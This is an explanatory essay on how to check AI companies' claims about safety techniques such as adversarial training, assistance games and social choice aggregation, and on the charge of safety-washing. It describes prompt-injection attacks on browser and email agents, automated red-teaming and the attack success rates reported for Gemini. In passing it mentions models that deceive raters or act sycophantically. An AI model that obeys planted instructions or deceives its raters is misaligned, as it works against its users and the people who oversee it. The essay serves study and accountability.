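# Checking whether AI companies use the safety techniques they name

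## What companies say about safety techniques, and what counts as using one

Companies that build large AI models publish a good deal about how they make those models safe, and often name their methods, such as training on human feedback, adversarial training, filters and written constitutions. A technique claim is a company's statement that it uses, or will use, a named method to make its AI safer. Customers, insurers, investors and legislators rely on these claims but mostly cannot check them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that publishing more would not solve this by itself, because many of the details are confidential, often for good reason, and take an expert to interpret.

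OpenAI made a typical claim about a safety technique on 22 December 2025, when it announced a security update for the agent in ChatGPT Atlas, its web browser. The agent could read pages, click and type on a user's behalf. This exposed it to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, hoping the agent will obey them. According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the update included "a newly adversarially trained model and strengthened surrounding safeguards".

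This is a fairly good statement of its kind. It names a technique and a product, and the post adds that the new model had already gone to every Atlas user. But the post doesn't give the model's version name, so an outsider cannot tell whether the same model also ran in other OpenAI products. It describes training agents against an automated attacker but doesn't say whether this was a short round late in the model's training or something earlier and larger. It also omits the number of attacks, the amount of computing used, and the attackers' success rates before and after this training.

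It is also unclear whether OpenAI still does this. A notice on OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) now describes the browser as deprecated, and OpenAI told users that Atlas would stop working on 9 August 2026. OpenAI planned to move the agent's browsing abilities into a new ChatGPT desktop app, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026). The December 2025 post doesn't establish whether the adversarial training moved with them.

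### How a model is made

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the weights on an enormous quantity of text until the predictions are good. The resulting model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, the developer turns it into a product by training it further on example answers, on people's ratings of its answers, or on ratings from another AI. When the model runs, the company adds safeguards around it, including standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message (the system prompt), classifiers that read inputs and outputs and block some of them, and limits on who gets access.

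A safety technique can enter at any of these points. A developer can remove dangerous material from the pretraining data, teach the model in post-training to refuse certain requests, or leave the weights alone and block those requests with a classifier. The choice affects which products a claim about the technique covers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights. Fable, the one on general release, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos relaxes some of these safeguards for vetted users. A claim about a technique that works through the weights therefore holds for both products or neither, while a claim about a classifier may hold for only one.

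The same card describes post-training in one sentence of its section on the training process. The model "underwent rigorous post-training and fine-tuning", with the aim of producing an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in a document that Anthropic calls Claude's constitution. The sentence includes the stage and the aim but not the method. The word "model" is also ambiguous, because Anthropic takes snapshots at various points in training and keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. A technique could be present in the released version and absent from another that the company tests or uses internally.

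### Three techniques

An assistance game models a human and a machine working together toward a goal that only the human knows. Both receive the same payoff. To learn the goal, the machine starts by assigning probabilities to what the human might want, then revises them as it observes what the human does.

Suppose a user tells an email assistant to clear the inbox. The assistant assigns a 70% probability to the user wanting old messages archived and 30% to the user wanting them deleted. A correct choice scores 1, archiving messages the user wanted deleted scores 0, and deleting messages the user wanted to keep scores −10. Asking first subtracts 0.1. Deleting then has an expected value of 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 10 = −6.7, archiving has 0.7, and asking first has 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the assistant asks. If it had earlier seen the user restore a deleted message, its confidence in archiving might already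 be above 90%, and it would archive without asking. A machine with the fixed goal "empty the inbox" has no reason to ask in either case.

A developer is using assistance games only if it built uncertainty about the human's goal into the training or into the way the machine chooses its actions. A user cannot see that in a chat window. A chatbot that asks a clarifying question may do so only because the people who rated its answers during post-training liked questions.

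Adversarial training means training a model on inputs chosen to make it fail, so that it fails less often. It has a strict mathematical form:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, f_θ for the model with those weights, x for an input from the training data D, y for the right answer, and L for the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is. An attacker may alter the input by any change δ from a permitted set Δ. The inner part of the formula is a search, for each input, for the permitted change that makes the model most wrong. The outer part adjusts the weights to shrink that worst error, averaged over the data. Training repeats both steps because the worst change for the old weights may not be the worst for the new ones. If three permitted wordings of a request produce losses of 0.1, 0.3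 and 2.0, ordinary training on the first wording changes the weights very little, while adversarial training adjusts them to reduce the loss of 2.0.

For images, the permitted set is easy to define as all changes that alter no pixel by more than some tiny amount. Nobody has a comparable description of all the ways to word an attack on a language model, and companies use the term "adversarial training" more loosely. Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, explicitly use it to mean "any method that trains on adversarial data".

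The researchers' own procedure, used in developing Gemini 2.5, began with a large and varied set of invented conversations in which the model used tools such as email. An automated red team (software that tries to make the model fail) then produced many thousands of successful attacks to plant in those conversations. For each attack, the researchers generated a response in which the model ignored the planted instruction and did what the user had asked, and they fine-tuned the model on these responses. Alongside the fine-tuning, they used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

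The fine-tuning part uses attacks collected in advance, whereas the formula requires a new search against the current weights. For Atlas, OpenAI describes something closer to the formula. Its automated attacker repeatedly tries an injection on a simulated agent and revises it based on the agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI then trains updated agents, prioritizing attacks that currently succeed. This training still covers only the attacks that the attacker finds. Both companies can truthfully call their methods "adversarial training", but a reader who takes the term to mean the formula will think both did more than they did.

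Social choice aggregation uses an explicit rule to combine many people's differing preferences into one decision, and the choice of rule can change the decision. Suppose three voters are deciding how a chatbot should respond to a question about drug doses. Ana and Ben both rank a full answer first, an answer with a warning second and a refusal last. Chen ranks the answer with a warning first, the refusal second and the full answer last. If the option with the most first places wins, the chatbot gives the full answer, by two votes to one. If the option with the fewest last places wins, it gives the answer with a warning, which nobody ranked last.

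Ordinary training on human feedback also combines many people's ratings into one model, but a company can do this without choosing a rule for combining them, or even knowing what rule its training amounts to. A company that says only that it consulted the public has therefore not claimed to use social choice aggregation. To make that claim, it would have to name the rule and the decision the rule produced.

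### Where the claims appear

Research papers and posts give the most technical detail but usually have the weakest link to a product. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% concerned making better use of human feedback, 24% interpreting a model's internal workings, and 13% robustness, which includes resistance to attack. Publication counts can understate or overstate the safety techniques a company uses. Companies keep some safety work private, for instance so that attackers do not learn about their defenses. Some published ideas, meanwhile, had not reached products. Delaney and colleagues considered debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge, too early in its development to help with deployed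 systems.

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its training, tests and safeguards. Because it covers a particular release, it is the natural place to look for a statement that the developer used a technique in that product. However, it may contain little detail about training, as the one-sentence account of post-training quoted above shows.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which risks it will test for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies' policies and describes parts they share, such as capability thresholds, protection of model weights, and measures against misuse. The frameworks tend to mention specific techniques as examples, which doesn't commit the company to using any of them. According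 to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), Meta's framework prescribes no fixed set of measures but mentions options such as fine-tuning, misuse filtering and staged release, while xAI's refers at a high level to safety training, system prompts and filters. Some of this vagueness has a practical reason. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), an industry document, notes that suitable measures differ between a model whose weights anyone can download and one that customers reach only through the company's servers.

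A published behaviour specification sets out how a company wants its model to act, not how the company trains it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes itself as a detailed account of Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour. On its Transparency Hub, a web page about its voluntary commitments, Anthropic adds that the constitution builds on its 2022 Constitutional AI methods, in which an AI judges a model's answers against written principles. "Builds on" doesn't specify how much of the 2022 procedure the company still uses. The same page introduces a list of risk-assessment practices with "we may employ the following techniques", and "may" makes that statement almost impossible to disprove.

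Securities filings are the newest source of company statements about safety. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, mentions a commitment to AI safety on its cover when explaining the company's legal structure. The cover also states that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US regulator, has not judged whether the prospectus is accurate, so registration does not verify any technical statement in it. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the filing warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) read the same text as playing down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. General warnings and commitments like these are not technique claims,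 because they name no method that anyone could look for.

### Levels of use

"We use adversarial training" can describe anything from an experiment to a standing practice across a whole product line. A five-level scale distinguishes these degrees of use. The examples show the level that the published evidence supports, though the companies may have done more than they published.

| Level of use | Example |
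|---|---|
| 1. Named only | Staged release, as a possible measure in Meta's framework (Future of Life Institute) |
| 2. Studied in research | Debate between two AIs, as of 2024 (Delaney and colleagues) |
| 3. Tried on a product model | A filter for statistically odd text, tested on Gemini 2.0 (Shi and colleagues) |
| 4. Used in a released product | Adversarial fine-tuning in Gemini 2.5 (Shi and colleagues) |
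| 5. Used in every product the claim covers, and still in use | No example here; the Atlas update reached all users in December 2025, but OpenAI has since retired Atlas |

Level 5 requires both coverage and continuation. Continuation is harder to show because the evidence goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, as the company changes the model or the software around it. A level 5 claim therefore needs a date, and fresh evidence after a new release.

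Checking a technique claim means finding out whether the company used the technique, and whether it did so in the way it described. A company can use a technique but describe it inaccurately without meaning to hide anything. In November 2025, Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5. The card had said that the company trained only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning benchmark, but the training data had also included the public test set. The reported scores came from a separate set, on which the company had not trained. The error concerned data for a capability test, but a company could misdescribe its use of a safety technique in the same way.

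A company can use a technique without it working well, as the Gemini results show. Shi and colleagues ran three kinds of attack in two scenarios, each time letting the attack adapt to the model. The average success rate across the six combinations was about 89% against Gemini 2.0 and about 42% against the adversarially trained Gemini 2.5. The two models differed in more than this training, so the comparison does not isolate its effect. One attack, in a scenario built around calendar events, still succeeded 94.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5. An older set of attacks, prepared against Gemini 2.0, had shown a much larger improvement, with success falling from 92% to 18%.

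Good results don't prove that a company used a technique either. In the same calendar scenario, against the same kind of attack, the researchers gave the older Gemini 2.0 a written warning in its prompt not to reveal private information. Attacks succeeded 10.8% of the time, even though the model had no adversarial fine-tuning. Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 brought the rate to 6.2%. Someone who saw only the low rate of successful attacks could easily have credited it to adversarial fine-tuning.

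## The criticism known as safety-washing

Safety-washing means presenting a company, product or piece of research as safer or more safety-minded than it is. The term is modeled on "greenwashing", the older charge that companies exaggerate what they do for the environment. People apply it to lies, vague promises and accurate but misleading statements, and each takes different evidence to prove.

### Where the word came from

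*Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022) proposed the word on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers. The post begins with the example of a two-acre butterfly preserve that the oil company Chevron owns in southern California. Chevron reportedly spends little on the preserve and many millions advertising it on television, though Scholl warned that these figures came from a book hostile to the company. A milder example is the hotel sign that asks guests to reuse their towels. Scholl guessed that such signs do a little good and that some of the people who put them up sincerely care. So from the start, the word covered behaviour that could be partly sincere and somewhat useful.

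Scholl expected more safety-washing as money and attention flowed into AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. One new company had already described training models to use every software interface in the world as the "safest path to general intelligence". A commenter remembered hearing the term "safety-washing" earlier, in AI ethics circles in 2018.

A similar post on the Effective Altruism Forum a few months later extended the comparison to humanewashing, such as putting a picture of a rustic barn on a carton of eggs from a factory farm. Critics who use "safety-washing" this broadly apply it to several tactics. A company can adopt whichever idea of safety is most convenient for it, or say "safety" when it means that its chatbot avoids hateful remarks. It can show off its safety team to journalists while giving the team little power. The term had already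 stretched beyond false advertising to include ridicule, such as a company promoting the view that people who worry about dangerous AI are crazy.

Some of the people misled care a great deal about safety. One commenter under Scholl's post had left a well-paid job to work on AI policy in the European Parliament, and later decided that the move had only looked like a contribution. Scholl worried that others help build more powerful AI because an organisation's leaders talk about safety, even when the organisation spends little on it.

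### Capability gains reported as safety gains

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses the word in a narrower, testable sense. A more capable model often scores better on safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) without any extra work on safety, and a company can then advertise the higher score as safety progress.

To find out which benchmarks allow this, the researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions. They combined the twelve into one capabilities score per model. This was a weighted sum, with the weights chosen to spread the models as far apart as possible (the first principal component), and it captured about 71% of the variation in the scores. For each safety benchmark, they then compared the models' order on safety with their order on capability, using Spearman's rank correlation.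 When no models tie, it is:

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here n is the number of models and d_i is the difference between model i's two ranks. Suppose four models rank 1, 2, 3 and 4 on capability and 1, 3, 2 and 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The value of ρ ranges from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite orders.

The table shows some of the results for chat models. A higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

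| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts correctly | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to defeat refusals | −0.31 |
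| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The general ability tests correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, so the benchmarks in the first four rows correlated with capability about as strongly as capability tests do with each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined had this problem. The more capable models did worse on sycophancy and weapons knowledge.

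These correlations describe a particular set of models. When adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024) presented the work on LessWrong in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a reader objected that more capable models tend to be newer and may have had more safety training, which could produce a correlation by itself. Anyone could also lower a benchmark's correlation by picking the right models. The reply conceded that the correlations depend on the choice of models and don't show causation, but defended them as a starting point for working out which safety problems will persist as models grow.

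Newer results for AI agents are also mixed. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures models' tendency toward dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between general capability and safety. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that the correlation can depend on the scoring rule. In the R-Judge benchmark, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. Scores that weighted both kinds of record equally had a correlation of 0.71 with a general knowledge test, while scores that counted only the safe records had a correlation of 0.16. The benchmark's official score was an even worse measure of judgement, since a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 real models.

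A company could carry out adversarial training exactly as it described and still report a safety score that rose mainly because the model became more capable.

### Safety work as an argument against regulation

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that safety techniques can help companies influence the law, whether or not the techniques work. They start from the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between avoiding a rule and changing it. A company avoids a rule when, for example, it encrypts personal data and then argues that privacy law no longer applies. They argue that alignment techniques and tests for dangerous abilities can help companies change future rules.

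Critics argue that the promises in companies' safety frameworks are worth little unless the tests they depend on are rigorous. OpenAI has called its own tests "science-backed", but when governments considered binding rules, companies stressed how immature the science was. In 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave this as a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early" in California. On this view, companies cite the tests' rigour to support self-regulation and their immaturity to put off legislation. Companies also fund outside research on such tests, which gives the arrangement more credibility.

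Yew and Judge worry that officials will mistake an alignment technique's aim for its result. Their example is Anthropic's Constitutional AI. A document from the European Parliament's archive unit stated that this method "ensures" that the AI follows its rules, which no training method can guarantee. If officials believe this claim, they may see less need for people to oversee the system, and it may become harder to determine who is liable when it fails.

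The argument about tests is weaker than it appears, because the companies' two statements could both be true. A test can be good enough to guide a company's own decisions but too unsettled to write into law. Yew and Judge say they are not calling the techniques ineffective. They show that companies benefit from describing safety work in this way, but proving that companies do the work for that reason would take evidence of motive, such as internal correspondence.

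### Formal policy and daily practice

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations adopt many policies, departments and procedures because society expects them to. These make an organisation look legitimate, whether or not they help its work. Following them closely often gets in the way of the work, so organisations let daily practice drift away from formal policy, a gap known as decoupling. They also inspect less and rely instead on what Meyer and Rowan called a "logic of confidence and good faith".

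Decoupling can happen without anyone lying. The people who write an AI company's safety framework may believe that the engineers follow it, while the engineers, facing a launch date, assume that it allows exceptions. The theory gives a reason to expect such gaps, and the Future of Life Institute has reported one between AI companies' rhetoric and their behaviour. But establishing that a particular company has skipped a particular technique requires examining its work.

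Greenwashing researchers have been able to check companies' claims because they had emissions data to compare them with. In the 1990s the US Department of Energy set up a voluntary registry where companies could report cuts in their greenhouse gas emissions. *Strategic environmental disclosure* (Kim and Lyon, 2011) compared the reported cuts with the companies' actual emissions. About 60% of the participating companies had increased their emissions, while companies that stayed out tended to reduce theirs, according to the University of Michigan's *Power companies turn on the greenwash*. A summary of the study, also titled *Strategic Environmental Disclosure*, attributes this to selective disclosure. For example, a company that saved 10,000 tons at one plant and added 50,000 elsewhere could report only the saving.

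These figures show that a company's reported improvements can be a poor guide to its overall record. They don't show that joining the registry made companies pollute more, since companies with rising emissions may have had more reason to join. AI safety has no equivalent of total emissions, so nobody can repeat the study for AI companies as a whole.

### Four faults under one name

Critics who accuse a company of safety-washing may mean that its claim is false, vague, true but trivial, or true but misleading about its safety practices as a whole.

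A company's claim about a technique is false if the company did not use the technique as it said. Proving this takes direct evidence, such as training records, the code that ran, or testimony from engineers, some of which may come out in lawsuits over safety claims. Indirect signs are weaker evidence than they seem. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) presents a manufacturer as a high-confidence case of exaggerated AI use. The manufacturer said it had "fully deployed" an AI inspection system on all twelve production lines, but its own video showed a person checking parts by hand, and it had no recent AI patents or AI job advertisements. However, the person was checking parts that the system had flagged, so some system evidently existed, and the company could have bought it from a supplier. These signs justify questioning the claim, but they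 don't prove it false.

Vagueness is easier to prove because the evidence is in the text. A critic needs to find two substantially different readings that the wording allows equally. Yew and Judge discuss the term "open source", which can suggest that a company has released its training data as well as the model. Meta used the term for its Llama models despite a dispute over whether they qualified. The criticism is stronger if a company won't say which reading it meant, though careless writing could still explain the vagueness.

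Scores on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias, are an example of a claim that can be true but trivial. In one sample question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons poorly. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that accuracy on BBQ tracked reasoning tests more closely than it tracked other bias tests. BBQ was still the only bias benchmark that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

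BBQ also includes questions whose passages do give the answer. Its designers meant these as a comparison, and Ren and colleagues found that scores on them correlated with capability at 0.77. Google DeepMind still presented such scores as safety results. To prove that a claim is trivial, a critic has to show that the result would have been much the same without the safety work, ideally by testing the same model with and without it.

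Chevron's advertisements may describe its real preserve accurately and still mislead viewers about the company as a whole. Proving this fault in an AI company requires a list of all its models and products, including internal ones, showing which of them the technique covers. It also helps to show that the company left out unfavourable facts it knew. Google DeepMind would have committed this fault if it had reported only how much better Gemini 2.5 resisted an old set of attacks, but it also published how often attacks adapted to the new model still succeeded.

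A critic can show any of these faults without proving that anyone meant to deceive. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026), which compares exaggerated claims about AI to greenwashing, also distinguishes intentional deception from misleading communication.

### Objections and replies

The term "safety-washing" is easy to misuse. An accusation of greenwashing can be checked against a company's emissions, but researchers disagree about what would make advanced AI safe, so a critic can accuse a rival of safety-washing just for preferring a different approach. A team that makes chatbots less hateful is making AI safer in an ordinary sense, even if the critic cares only about human extinction.

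This objection can also be made against Ren and colleagues. They describe many methods in scalable oversight (research on supervising AI whose work people can't fully check) as repackaged capability research, although others think such supervision will be indispensable. adamk and colleagues hope for training methods that make every safety property improve along with capability. With such methods, safety benchmarks would correlate strongly with capability, and the 2024 test would flag them as open to safety-washing.

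One reply is to use more specific words. In a comment on Scholl's post, the researcher Andrew Critch suggested "existential safety" when the subject is the survival of humanity. The objection largely doesn't apply to claims about techniques anyway, because two people who disagree about the value of adversarial training can still agree on whether a company did it.

Another objection is that honest research may take years to reach a product, or never get there. Critics can accept this and object only when a company lets readers mistake its research for a description of its products. Ren and colleagues add that people often count a paper as safety research because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher wrote it. Dan Hendrycks, one of their co-authors, had earlier proposed in a comment under Scholl's post that papers claiming to reduce existential risk should include a questionnaire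 explaining how. Another commenter predicted that researchers would treat it as a formality, and that it would push people with nothing to say about safety into talking about it. A colleague of Hendrycks answered that a written explanation at least gives critics something specific to dispute, which is also a good reason to press companies for precise claims about their techniques.

Companies can also have good reasons for secrecy, such as hiding their defences from attackers and their training methods from competitors. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, often withholds its results, citing security and intellectual property. Yew and Judge object that the public then learns neither what the institute found nor whether the company acted on it, so the institute's involvement may reassure people more than it should. A company may be right to keep its evidence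 confidential, but its claim remains unverified until someone independent has examined that evidence.

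## Turning a statement into a claim that can be checked, and weighing the evidence

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) calls a claim verifiable when it is precise enough to be false and when evidence and arguments can bear on how likely it is to be true. Its examples range from a pledge to follow a stated protocol for using data to a pledge to "act in a way that aligns with society's interests". An inspector could compare the company's records with the protocol, but it is hard to think of a record that would settle the pledge about society. Most statements about safety techniques fall between these two, and a reader can often make them checkable by asking exactly what the company would have to have done for them to be true.

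### Sorting the sentence

A company's sentence about a safety technique may be an aspiration, a promise, a report of research, or a statement of fact about a product. OpenAI's posts about public input show how easy these are to confuse. In February 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, "In the future we want to consider much more broad public input." This is an aspiration, so nothing the company did later could make it false.

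Six months later, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) described a survey of about 1,000 people and said that the changes the company had adopted "will soon be implemented in the Model Spec", its published description of how its models should behave. The company could break this promise, but "soon" sets no deadline, so someone checking it has to choose a date and read the versions of the document published by then. Keeping the promise would show only that OpenAI had changed the document, since changing the model is a separate step.

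Another mistake is to assume that a company uses a technique in its products because its researchers tested it. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes training a language model on principles drawn from public votes. Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic, but the paper describes models trained for the study and doesn't show that Anthropic trained its commercial Claude models this way.

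Only a statement of fact about a product can be checked as it stands, and it may appear alongside other kinds of statement. OpenAI's December 2025 post on Atlas contains a claim about the new model, a hope that people will come to trust the agent as they would a security-aware colleague, and a promise to share more soon. OpenAI also writes, "We continuously train updated agent models against our best automated attacker." This reads as a fact about the present but also suggests something about future models, so it needs fresh evidence for each release.

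### Filling in the template

A statement of fact can then go into a template with six fields: the technique, the model and version, the stage at which the company applied the technique, the extent of use, the dates, and an observation that would show the claim to be false.

The table fills in the template for two sentences, one from xAI and one from OpenAI. xAI writes in its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026): "For certain domains, we also apply training techniques similar to those discussed in" a 2025 paper by Yuan and colleagues. That paper proposes training a model to give safe answers where it can, instead of training it only to refuse. OpenAI stated that automated red-teaming had produced "a new adversarially trained browser-agent checkpoint" (a saved copy of the model's weights) and that all Atlas users already had it.

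| Field | xAI's sentence | OpenAI's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Something "similar to" the method in a named paper | Training on attacks found by an automated attacker |
| Model and version | Grok 4.20 | The Atlas agent's new checkpoint, with no version name |
| Stage | Post-training | Further training of the agent, with no exact stage |
| Extent | "Certain domains", without names | All Atlas users |
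| Dates | By 7 April 2026 | In use by 22 December 2025, with no end date |
| What would show it false | Hardly anything, since a loose resemblance in two domains would fit | Training records without such attacks, or a user who still had the old checkpoint |

Two phrases make xAI's sentence hard to test. "Certain domains" could mean two topics or twenty, and "similar to" could cover anything from the paper's whole method to one borrowed idea. A checkable version might read, "We trained the Grok 4.20 released in April 2026 on chemistry and biology questions, using the method of Yuan and colleagues without changes." But xAI has not said this, so proving it false would not show that xAI's own statement is false. A fair critic would ask the company which domains and which parts of the method it meant. xAI is more specific elsewhere in the card, where it reports, for example, that it fine-tuned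 Grok 4.20 on examples that reason about its refusal policy and then used reinforcement learning on both harmful and harmless requests.

OpenAI's sentence claims both that the company trained the checkpoint on attacks and that every user had that checkpoint. Training records could show whether the first claim is true, but only deployment records could show whether the second is.

The last field, an observation that would contradict the claim, is usually the hardest to fill in. If nobody can name one, another field is probably still too vague. Naming an observation helps even if the public can't make it, because an auditor then knows which records to request, or to sample if there are too many to read.

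### Words that stretch

The technique field needs particular care, because a company can apply a technique's name to something much weaker.

Ordinary feedback training and assistance games both try to give people what they want, so someone could describe one as the other in good faith. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) points to two faults of ordinary feedback training that assistance games avoid. It can reward a model for deceiving raters, and it discourages the model from asking what the user meant because the model is trained to aim for one highly rated answer.

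The researchers built an assistance game in an environment based on Minecraft, with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible target structures. The human player knew which house to build, and the assistant had to infer it from the player's actions. In one case the assistant built the walls too high. When the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant worked out the right height and removed the rest.

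A developer that calls its method an "assistance game" should be able to point to a range of possible goals, a model of how people with those goals behave, and a training score that depends on the hidden goal. A score based only on people's ratings would not be enough.

"Social choice" can stretch further, because even ordinary feedback training follows a voting rule of sorts. In the usual method, a reward model gives each response a score, and developers adjust the scores until they predict which of two responses people will prefer. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that, under ideal conditions, this ranks responses in the same order as an eighteenth-century voting rule, the Borda count:

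$$\mathrm{Borda}(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim D}\left[P(y\succ y')\right]$$

Here y is a response, y′ is a second response drawn at random from the candidates D, and P(y ≻ y′) is the share of people who prefer y to y′. The ideal conditions are unlimited comparisons and freedom to give each response any score.

Suppose five people rank three ways of responding to a question about drug doses. Three of them prefer a full answer, then an answer with a warning, then a refusal. The other two prefer the answer with a warning, then the refusal, then the full answer. The full answer wins 60% of the votes against each rival, for an average of 0.6. The answer with a warning wins 40% against the full answer and 100% against the refusal, for an average of 0.7, so it comes first.

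Many developers, however, reduce each comparison to a majority vote before training. The full answer then beats both rivals by three votes to two and comes first. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces the Borda count with another voting rule, Copeland. The developers may have meant only to remove noise from the data.

If accidental rules of this kind counted, every chatbot trained on people's ratings would use social choice, and readers would learn nothing from the name. A developer should be said to use social choice only if it chose an explicit rule that others could apply to the same recorded preferences, and used the result in training.

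Huang and colleagues meet this standard. They had 1,002 American adults cast 38,252 votes on proposed principles for a chatbot, then sorted the voters into two groups with different opinions. They scored each principle by multiplying the estimated shares of the two groups that agreed with it. A principle with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would score 0.72, just below the cutoff of 0.723.

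The researchers still had to use judgement. They rejected or merged many proposals, and they set the cutoff so that the public constitution contained as many ideas as Anthropic's own. But because they published the votes and their calculations, a critic can see how a different cutoff would have changed the result.

The survey that OpenAI described in August 2025 falls short of the minimum. Participants ranked four possible answers to each prompt, and researchers and AI models used the results to propose changes. Internal reviewers then weighed the proposals against safety policy, planned product changes and practical limits. They adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside, so different reviewers could have made different changes from the same rankings. OpenAI called the process "collective alignment", and calling it social choice attributes a stronger claim to the company than it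 made.

Red-teaming and adversarial training are easy to confuse because both begin with attacks. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes red-teaming as probing a system's safety and security. Finding a weakness this way does not change the model. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) found that accounts of what developers did afterwards were often vague or missing, and warned that red-teaming could become "approval-stamping".

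Developers can also respond to an attack without training the model on it. OpenAI uses the attacks it finds on Atlas to improve monitoring and the safety instructions given to the agent, neither of which changes the model's weights. A claim of "adversarial training" should mean that the developer trained the model on attacks that had worked against it or an earlier version, and that the product named in the claim still uses the resulting weights.

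By this standard, a Google page crediting "automated red teaming" with making Gemini harder to attack does not by itself show that Google used adversarial training. The paper by Shi and colleagues does show this, because it describes the training. A sentence in xAI's card is harder to classify. In a passage about training, xAI says it also uses the model "to apply different adversarial attacks", but it doesn't say whether it trained on those attacks or only used them as tests.

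### Ranking the public evidence

Evidence supports a claim only through an argument, which may contain assumptions. In their 2020 report, Brundage and colleagues recommend a framework from aviation and nuclear safety for writing out the claim, the evidence and the argument separately, which makes those assumptions obvious. If the claim is that Google adversarially trained a current Gemini model, and the evidence is a paper about Gemini 2.5, the argument depends on the assumption that Google kept the technique in later models.

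The kinds of evidence below run from weakest to strongest on the question of whether a product received a technique.

A mention in a post is usually the weakest evidence, because companies also write about ideas they are still exploring. But details matter more than the type of document. OpenAI's post on Atlas states who received the new checkpoint, so it is better evidence for its claim than xAI's system card is for any particular method from the paper by Yuan and colleagues.

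A paper on a small research model shows that the company knows how to carry out the technique and has done so at least once. It may also give enough detail for a specialist to judge whether the technique matches its name. It doesn't show whether the technique works on a much larger model, whether it makes that model worse at other things, or whether the product team ever adopted it.

A paper on Gemini 2.5 by Shi and colleagues on the product team closes much of this gap. It explains that the attack data went into Gemini's training mixture after the expected loss of general ability did not occur. It also names one adversarially trained version, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Preview-04-17. That version was a preview, so a reader still has to assume that the final release kept the training.

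A system card that names the technique for a named model is even stronger evidence, because the company is describing the release itself, but it may contain little to show what the technique achieved. xAI says that safety training greatly improved Grok 4.20's resistance to attack. It reports that prompts written by users to defeat refusals led to violations 1% of the time in single-agent mode and 2% in multi-agent mode, but gives no figure for the same model without safety training. According to the news site VentureBeat, Google reported improvements over earlier models in its Gemini 3 card without giving absolute attack success rates. Without those rates, readers can't tell whether a halving, for example, was a fall from 80% to 40% or from 2% to 1%.

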